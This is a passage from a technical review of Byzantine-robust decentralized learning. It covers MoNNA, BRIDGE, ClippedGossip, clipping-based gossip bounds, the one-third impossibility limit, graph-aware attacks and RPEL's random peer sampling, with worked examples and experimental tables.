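| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Plain averaging did best because it still counts every honest worker. Krum and the medians tend to keep what is most common and discard the rest. NNA averages most of the models it receives, so this attack might harm it less than Krum, but Farhadkhani and colleagues did not test this attack.

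The lower bound assumes that honest peers' losses have different minima. A model with enough parameters may fit all honest peers' data at once, and then their gradients all vanish at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach an exact optimum in this case if the heterogeneity is mild.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) makes "mild" precise. It replaces the constant ζ² with a bound that may grow with the gradient:

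$$\frac1h\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla\bar\ell(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla\bar\ell(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The losses ½θ² and θ² from the discussion of LEARN made K infinite, but they fit this condition with G = 0 and B² = 1/9. Under the new condition, no guarantee is possible unless the share of Byzantine nodes, f/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). This limit, called the breakdown point, is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. The paper's experiments confirmed that training can break down when the Byzantine share is well below one half.

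Two later papers examine how close existing methods come to these limits. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different minima for which a valid robust rule returns the same aggregate, so any method that relies on that rule fails on at least one of them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves that, for a rule with coefficient κ, heterogeneity can cause an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. The proof uses an artificial rule that makes a small, permitted error in the same direction at every step, so training minimizes a slightly different loss. Both results concern the worst rule that satisfies the definition. A particular rule such as the trimmed mean may have a smaller error, but not one below the limit that applies to every algorithm.

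### How did MoNNA perform under attack?

Farhadkhani and colleagues compared MoNNA with LEARN and two methods for sparse networks, BRIDGE and ClippedGossip. The peers held different data, and the Byzantine peers used the four standard attacks. For "a little is enough" and "fall of empires", the researchers searched for the most harmful strength at each step. To simulate an unfavourable asynchronous network, they made every honest peer receive all the Byzantine models first, then filled the rest of its quorum with randomly chosen honest models.

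| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | 16 | 26 |
| Byzantine peers | 3 | 5 |
| Steps | 2,000 | 600 |
| Gradients per peer, MoNNA | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Gradients per peer, LEARN | 2,001,000 | 180,300 |
| Final accuracy, MoNNA | About 75% | About 95% |
| Final accuracy, LEARN | About 10% | About 10% |

Under all four attacks, MoNNA came close to the accuracy of ordinary training without Byzantine peers. BRIDGE did no better than guessing among ten classes, which gives an accuracy of 10%. ClippedGossip was about as accurate as MoNNA under label flipping, but on CIFAR-10 it also fell to 10% under sign flipping and "fall of empires".

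The one-exchange theorem doesn't cover these experiments because it allows only one Byzantine peer out of 16 and two out of 26. The extension to n > 5f allows the three and five used here, but by the formula in its proof, the peers would need 24 exchanges per step for CIFAR-10 and 41 for MNIST, and they used one. MoNNA therefore worked with far fewer exchanges than its guarantees require, at least against these attacks. In each attack, all Byzantine peers sent the same model to everyone, so no attack was designed to drive the honest models apart.

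BRIDGE and LEARN had looked much better in earlier tests. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that the BRIDGE tests used Byzantine nodes that only sent random vectors, and the LEARN tests involved no attack. They add that neither method uses momentum.

Further runs support this explanation. Without momentum, NNA's accuracy stayed at 10% under every attack. Momentum wasn't enough without NNA either. When the trimmed mean replaced NNA, accuracy reached only 50% on CIFAR-10 under sign flipping and "fall of empires", and about 10% under the other two attacks. Momentum with the geometric median did well under "a little is enough" but poorly under the other attacks.

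But the settings may have favoured momentum. The listed learning rates, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for MNIST, are the same for all methods. LEARN began with a batch of one image and added one per step, so its early gradients were very noisy, and it had no momentum to smooth them. NNA without momentum failed even under label flipping, which is suspicious because that attack is very mild. The comparison run without Byzantine peers also used momentum, so it can't show whether the other methods would have learned at these rates without an attack. There were also more Byzantine peers than LEARN can tolerate with minimum-diameter averaging, which would need 19 peers for f = 3 and 31 for f = 5. Only LEARN's version with RB-TM can tolerate that many.

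### Later improvements

Much of the later work on noise and speed again assumes a trusted server. Allouah and colleagues use a method closely related to NNA, called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector it receives with the average of that vector's nearest neighbours, as a MoNNA peer does for its own vector, then applies a median or trimmed mean to the results. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* combines this mixing with a second layer of momentum and compressed messages. If the method could work among peers, it would address communication, MoNNA's largest remaining overhead. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a bounded error. This connects Byzantine-tolerant training to the general theory of optimization with inexact gradients,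 including methods that converge faster than ordinary gradient descent.

The number of messages between peers is still as much of a problem as it was with LEARN. One exchange among 100 peers takes 9,900 full-size transfers, which is about 443 GB for ResNet18.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) aims to remove the remaining error by identifying Byzantine peers statistically. This method can work against attackers whose messages look different from honest ones over time. It can't determine whether J in the earlier example is Byzantine, so exact convergence requires an assumption about the honest peers' data that rules out such cases.

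## How many faulty neighbours can a sparse network tolerate?

If each of 100 peers sends its model to only eight neighbours, an exchange takes 800 transfers, instead of the 9,900 needed when every peer sends to every other. Some networks have to be sparse because their devices, such as sensors with short-range radios, can reach only nearby devices.

In a sparse network, the total number of Byzantine nodes is a poor measure of danger. One Byzantine node linked to every peer may do more harm than fifty that are each linked to only one. The outcome depends on how much influence Byzantine neighbours have on each honest peer and on how well the honest peers are connected to one another.

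### Gossip and connectivity

In gossip, each peer repeatedly moves a little towards its neighbours:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + s\sum_{j}w_{ij}(x_j-x_i)$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of peer i, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link, and s is a step size for communication. Suppose peers A, B and C form a line, with B in the middle, and hold the values 0, 3 and 9. With weights of 1 and s = 1/3, they move to 1, 4 and 7. Their average stays at 4 because each link changes the values at its two ends by equal and opposite amounts. With further steps, all three converge to 4.

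The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes this process. Its diagonal holds the total weight of each peer's links, and its other entries are $-w_{ij}$. For the line, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of disagreement, and gossip removes patterns with small eigenvalues slowly. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to perfect agreement. The second smallest, μ₂, is the graph's algebraic connectivity:

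$$\mu_2=\min_x\frac{\sum_{\text{links}}w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}$$

The numerator is the disagreement that peers can observe across their links, and the denominator is the total disagreement. If a graph has a bottleneck, its two halves can differ greatly while almost every peer agrees with all its neighbours, so μ₂ is small.

Nine fully connected nodes with unit weights have μ₂ = 9. A ring of nine has μ₂ ≈ 0.47, because values can change gradually around the ring. Each gossip step removes at least a fraction γ of the disagreement. With s = 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue, γ = μ₂/μ_max. The fully connected nodes have γ = 1 and agree after one step. The ring has γ ≈ 0.12 and may need 54 steps to shrink its disagreement by a factor of 1,000.

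Plain gossip is as vulnerable to a Byzantine neighbour as plain averaging, and the honest links then spread the damage.

### Early methods: trimming the neighbours' values

The first remedies replaced the sum over neighbours with a trimmed mean. *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) updates the model one coordinate at a time, which turns training into a series of one-dimensional problems. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* explains that this is slow for large models because each coordinate's gradient depends on the updates before it, so peers can't process the coordinates in parallel.

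*BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) removed this bottleneck. Each peer sends its whole model to its neighbours, drops the b largest and b smallest values it receives, averages the rest with its own, and then takes a gradient step. The main test divided the MNIST images among 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and linked each pair of nodes with probability 0.5.

| Method | Byzantine nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
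| Plain averaging with neighbours | 0 | 89.8% |
| Plain averaging with neighbours | 10 | 10.3% |
| ByRDiE | 10 | 89.2% |
| BRIDGE | 10 | 89.3% |
| Training alone | – | 84.3% |

The last row matters because a peer can always ignore its neighbours. Cooperation added about five percentage points here, but only against Byzantine nodes that sent random vectors.

Trimming works only on certain graphs, which LeBlanc and others described in 2013 using r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two disjoint groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. When links are two-way, a graph is 1-robust exactly when it is connected. This is a special case of a property that *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) states for one-way links.

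Higher values of r require more than ordinary connectivity. *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017) notes that an r-robust graph is at least r-connected, meaning that it can't be split by removing fewer than r nodes, but the converse is false. For example, suppose two cliques (fully connected groups) have ten nodes each, and each node is linked to one partner in the other clique. Splitting this graph requires removing ten nodes, but it is only 1-robust. If every node in one clique holds 0 and every node in the other holds 1, each node receives only one value that differs from its own. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end discards that value, so the cliques never agree.

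Yang and Bajwa use a related condition. If the Byzantine nodes and up to b further incoming links to each honest node are removed, a group of at least b + 1 nodes must still be able to reach every other remaining node. They describe checking this efficiently as an open problem, but found that the condition often holds in random graphs when every node has more than 2b neighbours.

### Why averaging neighbours' models is biased

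BRIDGE's convergence proof also assumes that all peers draw their data from one distribution. Without this assumption, averaging neighbours' models can give the wrong result even if no peer is Byzantine, because well-connected peers get too much weight. If nine peers form a star and each repeatedly replaces its value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values, the central peer's starting value ends up with 36% of the weight instead of an equal share of 11%. This unequal weighting is harmless if the same model minimizes every peer's loss, but otherwise the peers minimize a weighted average of their losses instead of the plain average.

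Robust rules add another bias, since they discard whatever is rare in the neighbourhood. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, showed this on a dumbbell graph, which has two cliques of ten peers joined by a single link. One clique had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Even without attackers, accuracy stayed at 50% with the trimmed mean or the geometric median. In each clique, the one peer linked to the other clique received one unusual model among many similar ones and disregarded it, so each clique learned only its own five digits. A third method, which keeps only models that do well on the peer's own data, failed in the same way.

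Adding one more link between the cliques raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286 and sped up ordinary gossip, but the three robust rules stayed at 50%.

Cliques can learn different models even when they have the same kind of data. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same two rules, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The average model within each clique was over 80% accurate, but the average of all 20 peers' models was below 30% because the cliques had drifted to different minima.

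### ClippedGossip

He and colleagues proposed keeping the structure of gossip and limiting how hard any neighbour can pull. The weights $w_{ij}$, including a peer's weight on itself, now add up to 1, and the update is

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\sum_j w_{ij}\big(x_i+\text{clip}(x_j-x_i,\tau_i)\big).$$

Clipping shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ and leaves the rest unchanged. An unusual neighbour can therefore still have some influence, and on the dumbbell network ClippedGossip learned all ten digits about as quickly as plain gossip.

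Peers can choose the weights with little global knowledge. A common choice is $w_{ij}=1/(\max(d_i,d_j)+1)$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of peer i. A Byzantine neighbour j can lie about $d_j$, but the weight peer i gives it can never exceed $1/(d_i+1)$.

Let φ be the largest share of any honest peer's weight that Byzantine neighbours hold. He et al. proved that one exchange brings the honest peers closer to their original average if φ < γ²/32. Even if every peer is connected to every other, this condition allows a Byzantine share of only about 3%. The paper gives γ = 0.35 and a Byzantine share of 10% as an example where the method is provably robust, but the constant from the proof gives a limit of 0.4% at that γ.

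The proof also needs a particular clipping radius:

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varphi_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2}$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the Byzantine share around peer i. No peer can compute this radius, because the sum covers only the honest neighbours and a peer does not know which ones they are. If it did, it could ignore the others.

For practical use, He and colleagues based the radius on the closest neighbours instead, but the guarantee doesn't cover this radius. Their formula also leaves out the factor $1/\varphi_i$, so at a Byzantine share of 10% the practical radius is at most about a third of the theoretical one, although they describe it as slightly smaller.

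Researchers disagree about how much this reliance on hidden information matters. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls it a major problem because the threshold is very sensitive and nobody knows what happens when it is too low. He et al. tried five fixed thresholds between 0.1 and 10 on a small dumbbell graph and saw similar accuracy with all five under three standard attacks. That is reassuring about those attacks, but none of them exploits the shape of the graph.

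### Adding up differences robustly

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found a clipping rule that peers can compute and that comes with a proof. It belongs to a general scheme in which each peer applies a robust rule F to the differences between its neighbours' models and its own:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i+s\,F\big((w_{ij},\,x_j-x_i)_j\big)$$

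If F is the ordinary weighted sum, this is plain gossip. Working with differences helps in two ways. The differences along each honest link still cancel in the average, apart from the error F introduces. If the honest peers already agree, the differences between them are all zero, so a suitable F leaves their values unchanged.

Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest peer. With unit weights, b is simply their number. F is suitable if its result is close to the sum of the honest differences $z_j$:

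$$\Big\|F-\sum_{\text{honest}}w_jz_j\Big\|^2\le\rho\, b\sum_{\text{honest}}w_j\|z_j\|^2$$

A smaller ρ means a better rule. In the practical clipping rule, each peer sorts its neighbours by their distance from its own model and uses the 2b-th largest distance as the clipping length. This achieves ρ = 2. (The published definition also divides the sum by the number of neighbours, but the proof uses the plain sum.)

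Suppose five honest peers, all linked to one another, hold 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the peer at 0 also has a Byzantine neighbour that sends 50. With b = 1, the clipping length is the second-largest distance, 4, so 50 counts as 4. The clipped differences add up to 14, and with s = 1/5 the peer moves to 2.8. Without the Byzantine neighbour, it would have moved to 2, the exact average. With that neighbour and no clipping, plain gossip would have moved it to 12. If the Byzantine neighbour sends a less conspicuous value, −3.5, the clipping length falls to 3.5 and the peer moves to 1.2, which is as far from the average as 2.8.

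Gaucher and colleagues then proved two bounds for one exchange, provided s ≤ 1/μ_max. Both μ₂ and μ_max refer to the graph of honest peers alone, and V is the variance of the honest models before the exchange. For the practical clipping rule, the bounds are

$$\frac1h\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|x_i^{\text{new}}-\bar x\|^2\le\big(1-s(\mu_2-4b)\big)V,\qquad \|\bar x^{\text{new}}-\bar x\|^2\le 4bs\,V .$$

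The first bound shows that honest peers get closer to their original average whenever 4b is below μ₂, because the honest links pull the peers together with a strength of at least μ₂ and the Byzantine neighbours can undo at most 4b of it. The second bound limits the bias, which is the shift in the honest peers' average.

Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, because neither requires the peers to stay in the honest convex hull.

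### Where the guarantees end

Gaucher and colleagues also proved that when 2b is at least μ₂, no algorithm can be r-robust on all graphs with those values of b and μ₂. They call an algorithm r-robust if it multiplies the average squared distance from the original honest average by at most r, for some r below 1.

The proof uses three cliques of m nodes each. Each node also has k neighbours in each of the other two cliques. One clique is Byzantine, and the honest nodes don't know which. Every honest node therefore has b = k Byzantine neighbours, and the two honest cliques together have μ₂ = 2k = 2b.

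Suppose the nodes in clique 1 hold x, clique 2 also reports x, and clique 3 reports y. Clique 1 can't rule out that clique 3 is the Byzantine one. If it is, the honest nodes already agree, and an r-robust algorithm must not change their values. Clique 1 therefore has to stay at x, as in the quasi-unanimity lemma.

Suppose clique 1 holds x, clique 2 holds y, and clique 3 is Byzantine. Clique 3 reports x to clique 1 and y to clique 2. By the argument just given, both honest cliques must keep their values, so the exchange brings them no closer to agreement.

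Extra honest neighbours don't prevent the attack. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, it works even though every honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. The attack does need many Byzantine nodes, which make up a third of the network.

The table compares the limit with what particular rules achieve. The third column gives the largest b that each condition allows when nine honest nodes are all linked to one another, so that μ₂ = 9.

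| | Condition | Largest b for nine honest nodes | Byzantine share in a fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | 2b < μ₂ | 4 | Under 1/3 |
| Practical clipping | 4b < μ₂ | 2 | Under 1/5 |
| Dropping the most distant neighbours | 8b < μ₂ | 1 | Under 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip with the theoretical radius | 8b < μ₂ | 1 | Under 1/9 |

The third rule is the same as nearest-neighbour averaging in a fully connected network. The last row gives Gaucher and colleagues' analysis of ClippedGossip, which guarantees tolerance of many more faulty neighbours than the original analysis did. IOS, an earlier rule, has a condition that becomes stricter as the network grows. In a fully connected network with 100 honest nodes, it is guaranteed to tolerate only one Byzantine node.

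With nine honest nodes, b = 2 is safe under practical clipping, since 4 × 2 = 8 is below 9. At b = 5, 2b is 10, which is more than 9, so the limit rules out any algorithm. This agrees with the classical result, because more than a third of the nodes (five of 14) are Byzantine.

The cases b = 3 and b = 4 lie in between. Gaucher and colleagues showed that clipping can reach the limit if the threshold depends on which neighbours are honest. It is an open question whether a rule that peers can compute also reaches it.

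In a network with variable delays, a peer can go ahead once the missing messages weigh at most b in total. This doubles ρ, so practical clipping needs 8b < μ₂.

### What the limit means for a particular graph

For the ring of nine, μ₂ is 0.47. A single Byzantine neighbour with unit weight gives 2b = 2, more than four times μ₂. No guarantee based on b and μ₂ holds with one Byzantine neighbour, and making all the weights smaller doesn't help because μ₂ shrinks with them.

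By the theorem, any given algorithm fails on some graph with these values of b and μ₂. It may still succeed on another graph with the same values, so the theorem doesn't rule out every such ring.

For example, add a tenth node, the hub, with links to all nine nodes of the ring, and suppose that at most one of the ten is Byzantine. If it is the hub, the honest nodes form the ring of nine and b = 1. Honest nodes that know the layout can still communicate reliably. Two ring nodes that aren't neighbours can send copies of each message clockwise, anticlockwise and through the hub, along routes that share no intermediate node. One Byzantine node can corrupt only one of the three copies, so the recipient trusts the majority. The nodes can then run the relay method of Pease and colleagues as if everyone had links to everyone else, and with f = 1 that method needs only four nodes. It succeeds because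 it uses the layout and the total number of Byzantine nodes, which b and μ₂ leave out.

Peers that know only their own neighbours are more vulnerable. In a construction by He and colleagues, clique A has one link to clique B and one to a Byzantine node, which pretends to be the gateway to a third clique. Every node in A holds 0. In the first case, B holds 0 and the imaginary clique holds 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the imaginary clique holds 0. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell whether the honest average is 0, as in the first, or 0.5, as in the second. One Byzantine node with two links can cause this however large the cliques are.

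### How bias builds up

A trusted server eliminates disagreement in one step, but peers on a sparse graph need many rounds, and Byzantine neighbours can shift the average in each one. As in averaging agreement, the total shift stays finite because the individual shifts shrink as the disagreement does.

With nine fully connected honest nodes and b = 1, the first exchange can shift the average by up to 2/3 of the honest nodes' standard deviation. Each exchange also shrinks that standard deviation to at most 2/3 of its previous size, so the shifts add up to at most 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 times the initial standard deviation. For b = 2, the shifts add up to at most 16.5 times the initial standard deviation.

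These totals are higher than they need to be. The first of the two bounds limits the new variance and the squared shift together, so a round that moves the average a long way must also bring the peers closer to one another. Accounting for this lowers the totals to 0.89 and 2.8 standard deviations. So with b = 2, one exchange always brings the peers closer to the original average, but after many exchanges they may agree on a point farther from it than they were at the start.

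For training, more rounds can still be worthwhile. Gaucher and colleagues combined their bounds with the convergence theorem for MoNNA, which accepts any exchange with the (α, λ)-reduction property. Writing u for 4b/μ₂, the squared gradient norm that remains after long training is of the order of

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{\gamma^2(1-u)^2}\ \text{ with one exchange per step, and }\ \frac{u\,\zeta^2}{\gamma(1-u)^2}\ \text{ with many.}$$

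The paper's main text leaves out the last square, but the appendix includes it. If γ = 0.1 and u = 0.2, the multiple of ζ² falls from about 156 to about 3. "Many" means roughly 1/(γ(1 − u)) exchanges, or 12.5 here, times a logarithmic factor. The one-exchange bound is probably loose, since it doesn't vanish when there are no Byzantine peers. The bound from He et al. for one exchange of ClippedGossip, φζ²/γ², does vanish in that case, but it requires the theoretical radius.

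### Attacks that use the graph

The standard attacks come from systems with a server and ignore who is connected to whom. Dissensus, an attack by He et al., is designed for gossip. The Byzantine neighbours of an honest peer send it models that counteract the influence of its honest neighbours. At a certain strength, the two cancel exactly and plain gossip leaves the peer's model unchanged. A stronger version drives neighbours' models apart. The Byzantine models can stay close to the target's own model, which makes them hard to filter out.

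In a fully connected network, the disturbances from Dissensus cancel in the average, but the peers still don't reach agreement because each one receives a message tailored to keep it where it is. He et al. state that Dissensus has no effect in such a network, which is true only of the average.

Gaucher and colleagues pointed out that Dissensus accounts for only the next exchange. Their Spectral Heterogeneity attack targets the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, which corresponds to μ₂. This pattern typically splits the graph where it is most weakly connected, and the attackers push the two sides in opposite directions. Both attacks require the attackers to know honest models across the network and to equivocate.

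He et al. first tested the Dissensus attack on a small averaging problem with four honest peers, two holding 0 and two holding 200. The trimmed mean and the median left large errors even when Byzantine neighbours had little weight. The error of ClippedGossip grew almost in proportion to φ/γ², as the theory predicts. When they trained models on a dumbbell network with 11 honest peers and up to three attackers, accuracy dropped significantly as φ rose. With many attackers, the average of all honest models was less accurate than the average within either clique, which suggests that the two cliques' models had diverged.

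On two less extreme graphs, with nine or ten honest peers and two attackers, ClippedGossip did best under all the attacks tested, followed by the geometric median. The Byzantine share in these tests was hundreds of times the limit in the original theorem.

Another experiment used a ring of five honest peers, each with two Byzantine neighbours. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack, but adding one more Byzantine neighbour to a single peer ruined training with either rule. ClippedGossip still worked, even though 2b was already about three times μ₂ before that neighbour was added. However, all the peers had the same kind of data, and the clipping radius was only 0.1. A peer that almost ignores its neighbours can do well in these conditions, so the result doesn't show that the peers cooperated.

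Gaucher and colleagues tested the limits more directly. They put 26 honest peers in two cliques of 13 and gave each peer eight neighbours in the other clique, so μ₂ was 16. They varied the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest peer, b, from one to 11. On this graph, practical clipping has a guarantee up to b = 3, and the impossibility result applies from b = 8.

In training on MNIST, practical clipping was highly resilient. Spectral Heterogeneity did more damage than Dissensus or "a little is enough" to the three other methods: ClippedGossip with a computable radius, IOS, and the rule that drops the most distant neighbours. The methods failed in the order the theory predicted. But the training experiments used only one run per setting, and MNIST is an easy task. On CIFAR-10, changes in the training loss under the two graph attacks did not always affect test accuracy.

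### Why other protocols tolerate more than a third

Some synchronous protocols in earlier sections need only an honest majority because they prevent equivocation, which the three-clique proof of the one-third limit depends on. If clique 3 had to report the same value to everyone, say y, then clique 1 would receive y from both other cliques. At least one of them must be honest, so clique 1 could safely move towards y.

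Preventing equivocation is harder on a sparse graph. Two neighbours of a Byzantine node may have no link over which to compare the messages it sent them, so signed copies have to travel through other peers. But according to He and colleagues, signatures require every node to have an identifier known to all the others, and this approach needs communication that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

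Protocols that tolerate more than a third of the nodes being Byzantine also guarantee less. Suppose three honest peers hold 1, 1 and 0, and two Byzantine peers both report 0 to everyone. If each honest peer takes the median, they all agree on 0, which is within the honest range. But the honest average is 2/3, and the squared distance from it to 0 is 4/9, twice the honest variance of 2/9. The honest peers are now, on average, farther from the honest average than before. No rule that gives everyone the same vector can guarantee an improvement once a third of the nodes are Byzantine, because the lower limit on κ, f/(n − 2f), is then at least 1.

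## How can many peers take part without all-to-all messages?

When every peer sends its model to every other, n peers make n(n − 1) transfers per exchange, so ten times as many peers cause about a hundred times as much traffic. These are the totals for one exchange of ResNet18 models, at 44.7 megabytes each:

| Peers | Transfers | Total traffic | Upload per peer | Total traffic with Bracha's reliable broadcast |
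|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 4.0 GB | 0.4 GB | 84 GB |
| 100 | 9,900 | 443 GB | 4.4 GB | 89 TB |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 44.7 TB | 44.7 GB | 89,000 TB |

In a network of 1,000 peers, a peer with a one-gigabit-per-second connection needs six minutes to upload its copies to the others for each exchange, and training takes hundreds or thousands of exchanges.

The last column assumes that every message in Bracha's protocol carries the full model. The sender sends n − 1 copies, and then all n nodes send two messages each to the n − 1 others, which multiplies the traffic by 2n + 1. Peers can avoid most of this traffic by forwarding coded fragments, since a large enough set of fragments is sufficient to rebuild the model. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Low Communication and Time Complexity* (Locher, 2024) reports that the standard fragment method needs three times the minimum traffic and presents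 an algorithm that needs only twice the minimum. For 1,000 peers, this algorithm would send about 89 TB instead of 89,000 TB.

The number of messages is harder to reduce. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (Hu, Yao and Li, 2026) cites a proof that every deterministic protocol among n peers needs on the order of n² messages per broadcast in the worst case. If 1,000 peers each broadcast once, that is about a billion messages. In the paper's protocol, small random committees acknowledge each message, and later committees also acknowledge the sender's earlier messages. This removes the second of Bracha's two phases, but it works only if messages arrive in a random order that no attacker controls. The proof for ByzSGD makes a similar assumption.

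No reliable broadcast protocol can reduce the traffic for 1,000 peers below 44.7 TB, because every peer still receives every model. To go lower, each peer must receive only a few of the models.

### Asking a few peers at random

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* presents RPEL, short for Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning. In each step, an honest peer does the following:

1. Update its own model with momentum, as in MoNNA.
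2. Choose s other nodes uniformly at random and ask them for their models.
3. Combine the replies with its own model, using a robust aggregation rule.

Peers draw new samples at every step, so the network has no permanent bottleneck and no position from which an attacker can isolate a particular peer. However, every peer must be able to reach every other, so the method can't be used in networks that are sparse because their radios have a short range.

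With 1,000 peers and s = 15, a step takes 15,000 transfers, or 0.67 TB, but 15 models may not be enough to protect a peer.

### How large must the sample be?

A robust rule needs a limit on how many of its inputs may be Byzantine. Let b̂ be that limit for one sample. A single sample that exceeds it can ruin a peer's model, so the limit has to hold in all hT samples, one for each of the h honest peers in each of the T steps.

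The paper first bounds the risk for one sample. The probability that it contains b̂ or more Byzantine peers is at most $e^{-sD}$, where

$$D=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y},\qquad x=\frac{\hat b}{s},\quad y=\frac{f}{n-1}.$$

D measures how far the share x is above the share y that a peer should expect. The risk for the whole run is at most hT times as large. To keep it below 1 − p, a peer therefore needs

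$$s\ge\frac1D\,\ln\frac{hT}{1-p}.$$

The number of peers, n, appears only inside the logarithm, so if the Byzantine share stays the same, the sample has to grow only with log n, and total traffic with n log n.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 peers are Byzantine and s = 15. An honest peer draws from 999 others, so the probability of getting exactly k Byzantine peers is

$$\binom{100}{k}\binom{899}{15-k}\Big/\binom{999}{15}.$$

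A sample contains 1.5 Byzantine peers on average. The peer aggregates 16 models, including its own, so it loses its honest majority if eight or more are Byzantine. Summing the probabilities for k ≥ 8 gives about 0.000027 per sample, or one in 36,000. Over 200 steps, 900 honest peers draw 180,000 samples, so about five will lack an honest majority. The chance that every sample has one is below 1%.

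Slightly larger samples make a big difference:

| Sample size | Transfers per step | Traffic per step | Expected samples without an honest majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15,000 | 0.67 TB | 4.9 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 1.07 TB | 0.009 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 1.34 TB | 0.0003 |

A sample of 30 is therefore enough to preserve the honest majority, with 3% of the all-to-all traffic. The formula with D is more conservative and gives a sample size of 34 at p = 0.99.

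In a simulation of 100,000 peers, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 replies per sample were enough to preserve an honest majority for 200 steps in all five runs. However, an exact calculation gives a risk of about 6% per run that at least one of the 18 million samples fails, and five runs could easily miss a failure that rare.

### What the theorem covers

With probability p over the samples, the squared gradient norm at each honest peer's model, averaged over the run, is of the order of

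$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}}+\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\,\zeta^2 .$$

As with MoNNA, longer training removes only the first term. This term matches MoNNA's if every peer samples all the others. The remaining error is of the order of (f/n)ζ², the best possible, if the samples are large enough that even the worst has a Byzantine share close to the whole network's. The paper's simpler formula for s ensures this up to a constant factor and gives 545 replies for 1,000 peers and 683 for 100,000.

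The proof uses the (α, λ)-reduction from the analysis of MoNNA, in which every exchange must shrink the variance of the honest models. With $\hat h=s+1-\hat b$ for the number of honest models that a sample is sure to contain, one exchange multiplies the variance by at most

$$\alpha=6\kappa+\frac{6(h-\hat h)}{(h-1)\hat h}.$$

The part with κ is the error that Byzantine replies cause in the aggregation rule. The other part arises because honest peers sample different honest models, which would keep their own models somewhat different even without an attack.

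Bringing α below 1 requires more than an honest majority. No rule can have κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), so b̂ must be less than an eighth of s + 1. With 100 Byzantine peers out of 1,000, the average sample is 10% Byzantine, and keeping all 180,000 samples below 12.5% would take roughly 750 replies per peer. In a network of 100,000 with the same Byzantine share, about 5,500 replies per peer would be enough. The required sample size does grow logarithmically, but the theorem doesn't justify samples of 15 or 30 at this Byzantine share.

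The paper also states that RPEL withstands attackers who change identity between steps. The sampling bound still holds in that case, but the convergence guarantee can't, because Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound then applies even to methods with momentum.

### RPEL under attack

In the experiments, RPEL worked with far more Byzantine replies than the theorem allows. The peers used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. The attackers looked at the honest models in a peer's sample before replying and could send each peer a different reply.

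| | MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Byzantine peers | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Sample size | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Largest Byzantine share of the models combined | 44% | 37.5% | 43% |
| Transfers per step | 1,500 | 450 | 120 |
| All-to-all transfers | 9,900 | 870 | 380 |

On CIFAR-10, RPEL reached close to 75% accuracy under the sign flipping, "fall of empires" and "a little is enough" attacks. Sampling all 19 other peers did not clearly improve this. On MNIST, accuracy was very high in both settings. With 100 peers and samples of 15, RPEL could handle at most ten attackers, because with more, some sample would probably lose its honest majority. Each result comes from only two or three runs, and on CIFAR-10 the data differed only mildly between peers.

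In tests where every method made the same number of transfers, RPEL was more accurate than three methods for fixed graphs, including ClippedGossip and the practical clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues. The difference was largest with few links per peer, and most consistent for the honest peer with the worst model. On a fixed graph, a peer with bad neighbours keeps them for the whole run. The fixed graphs were random and didn't necessarily meet the connectivity conditions of the older methods, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of changing neighbours.

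### Why peers ask for models instead of sending them

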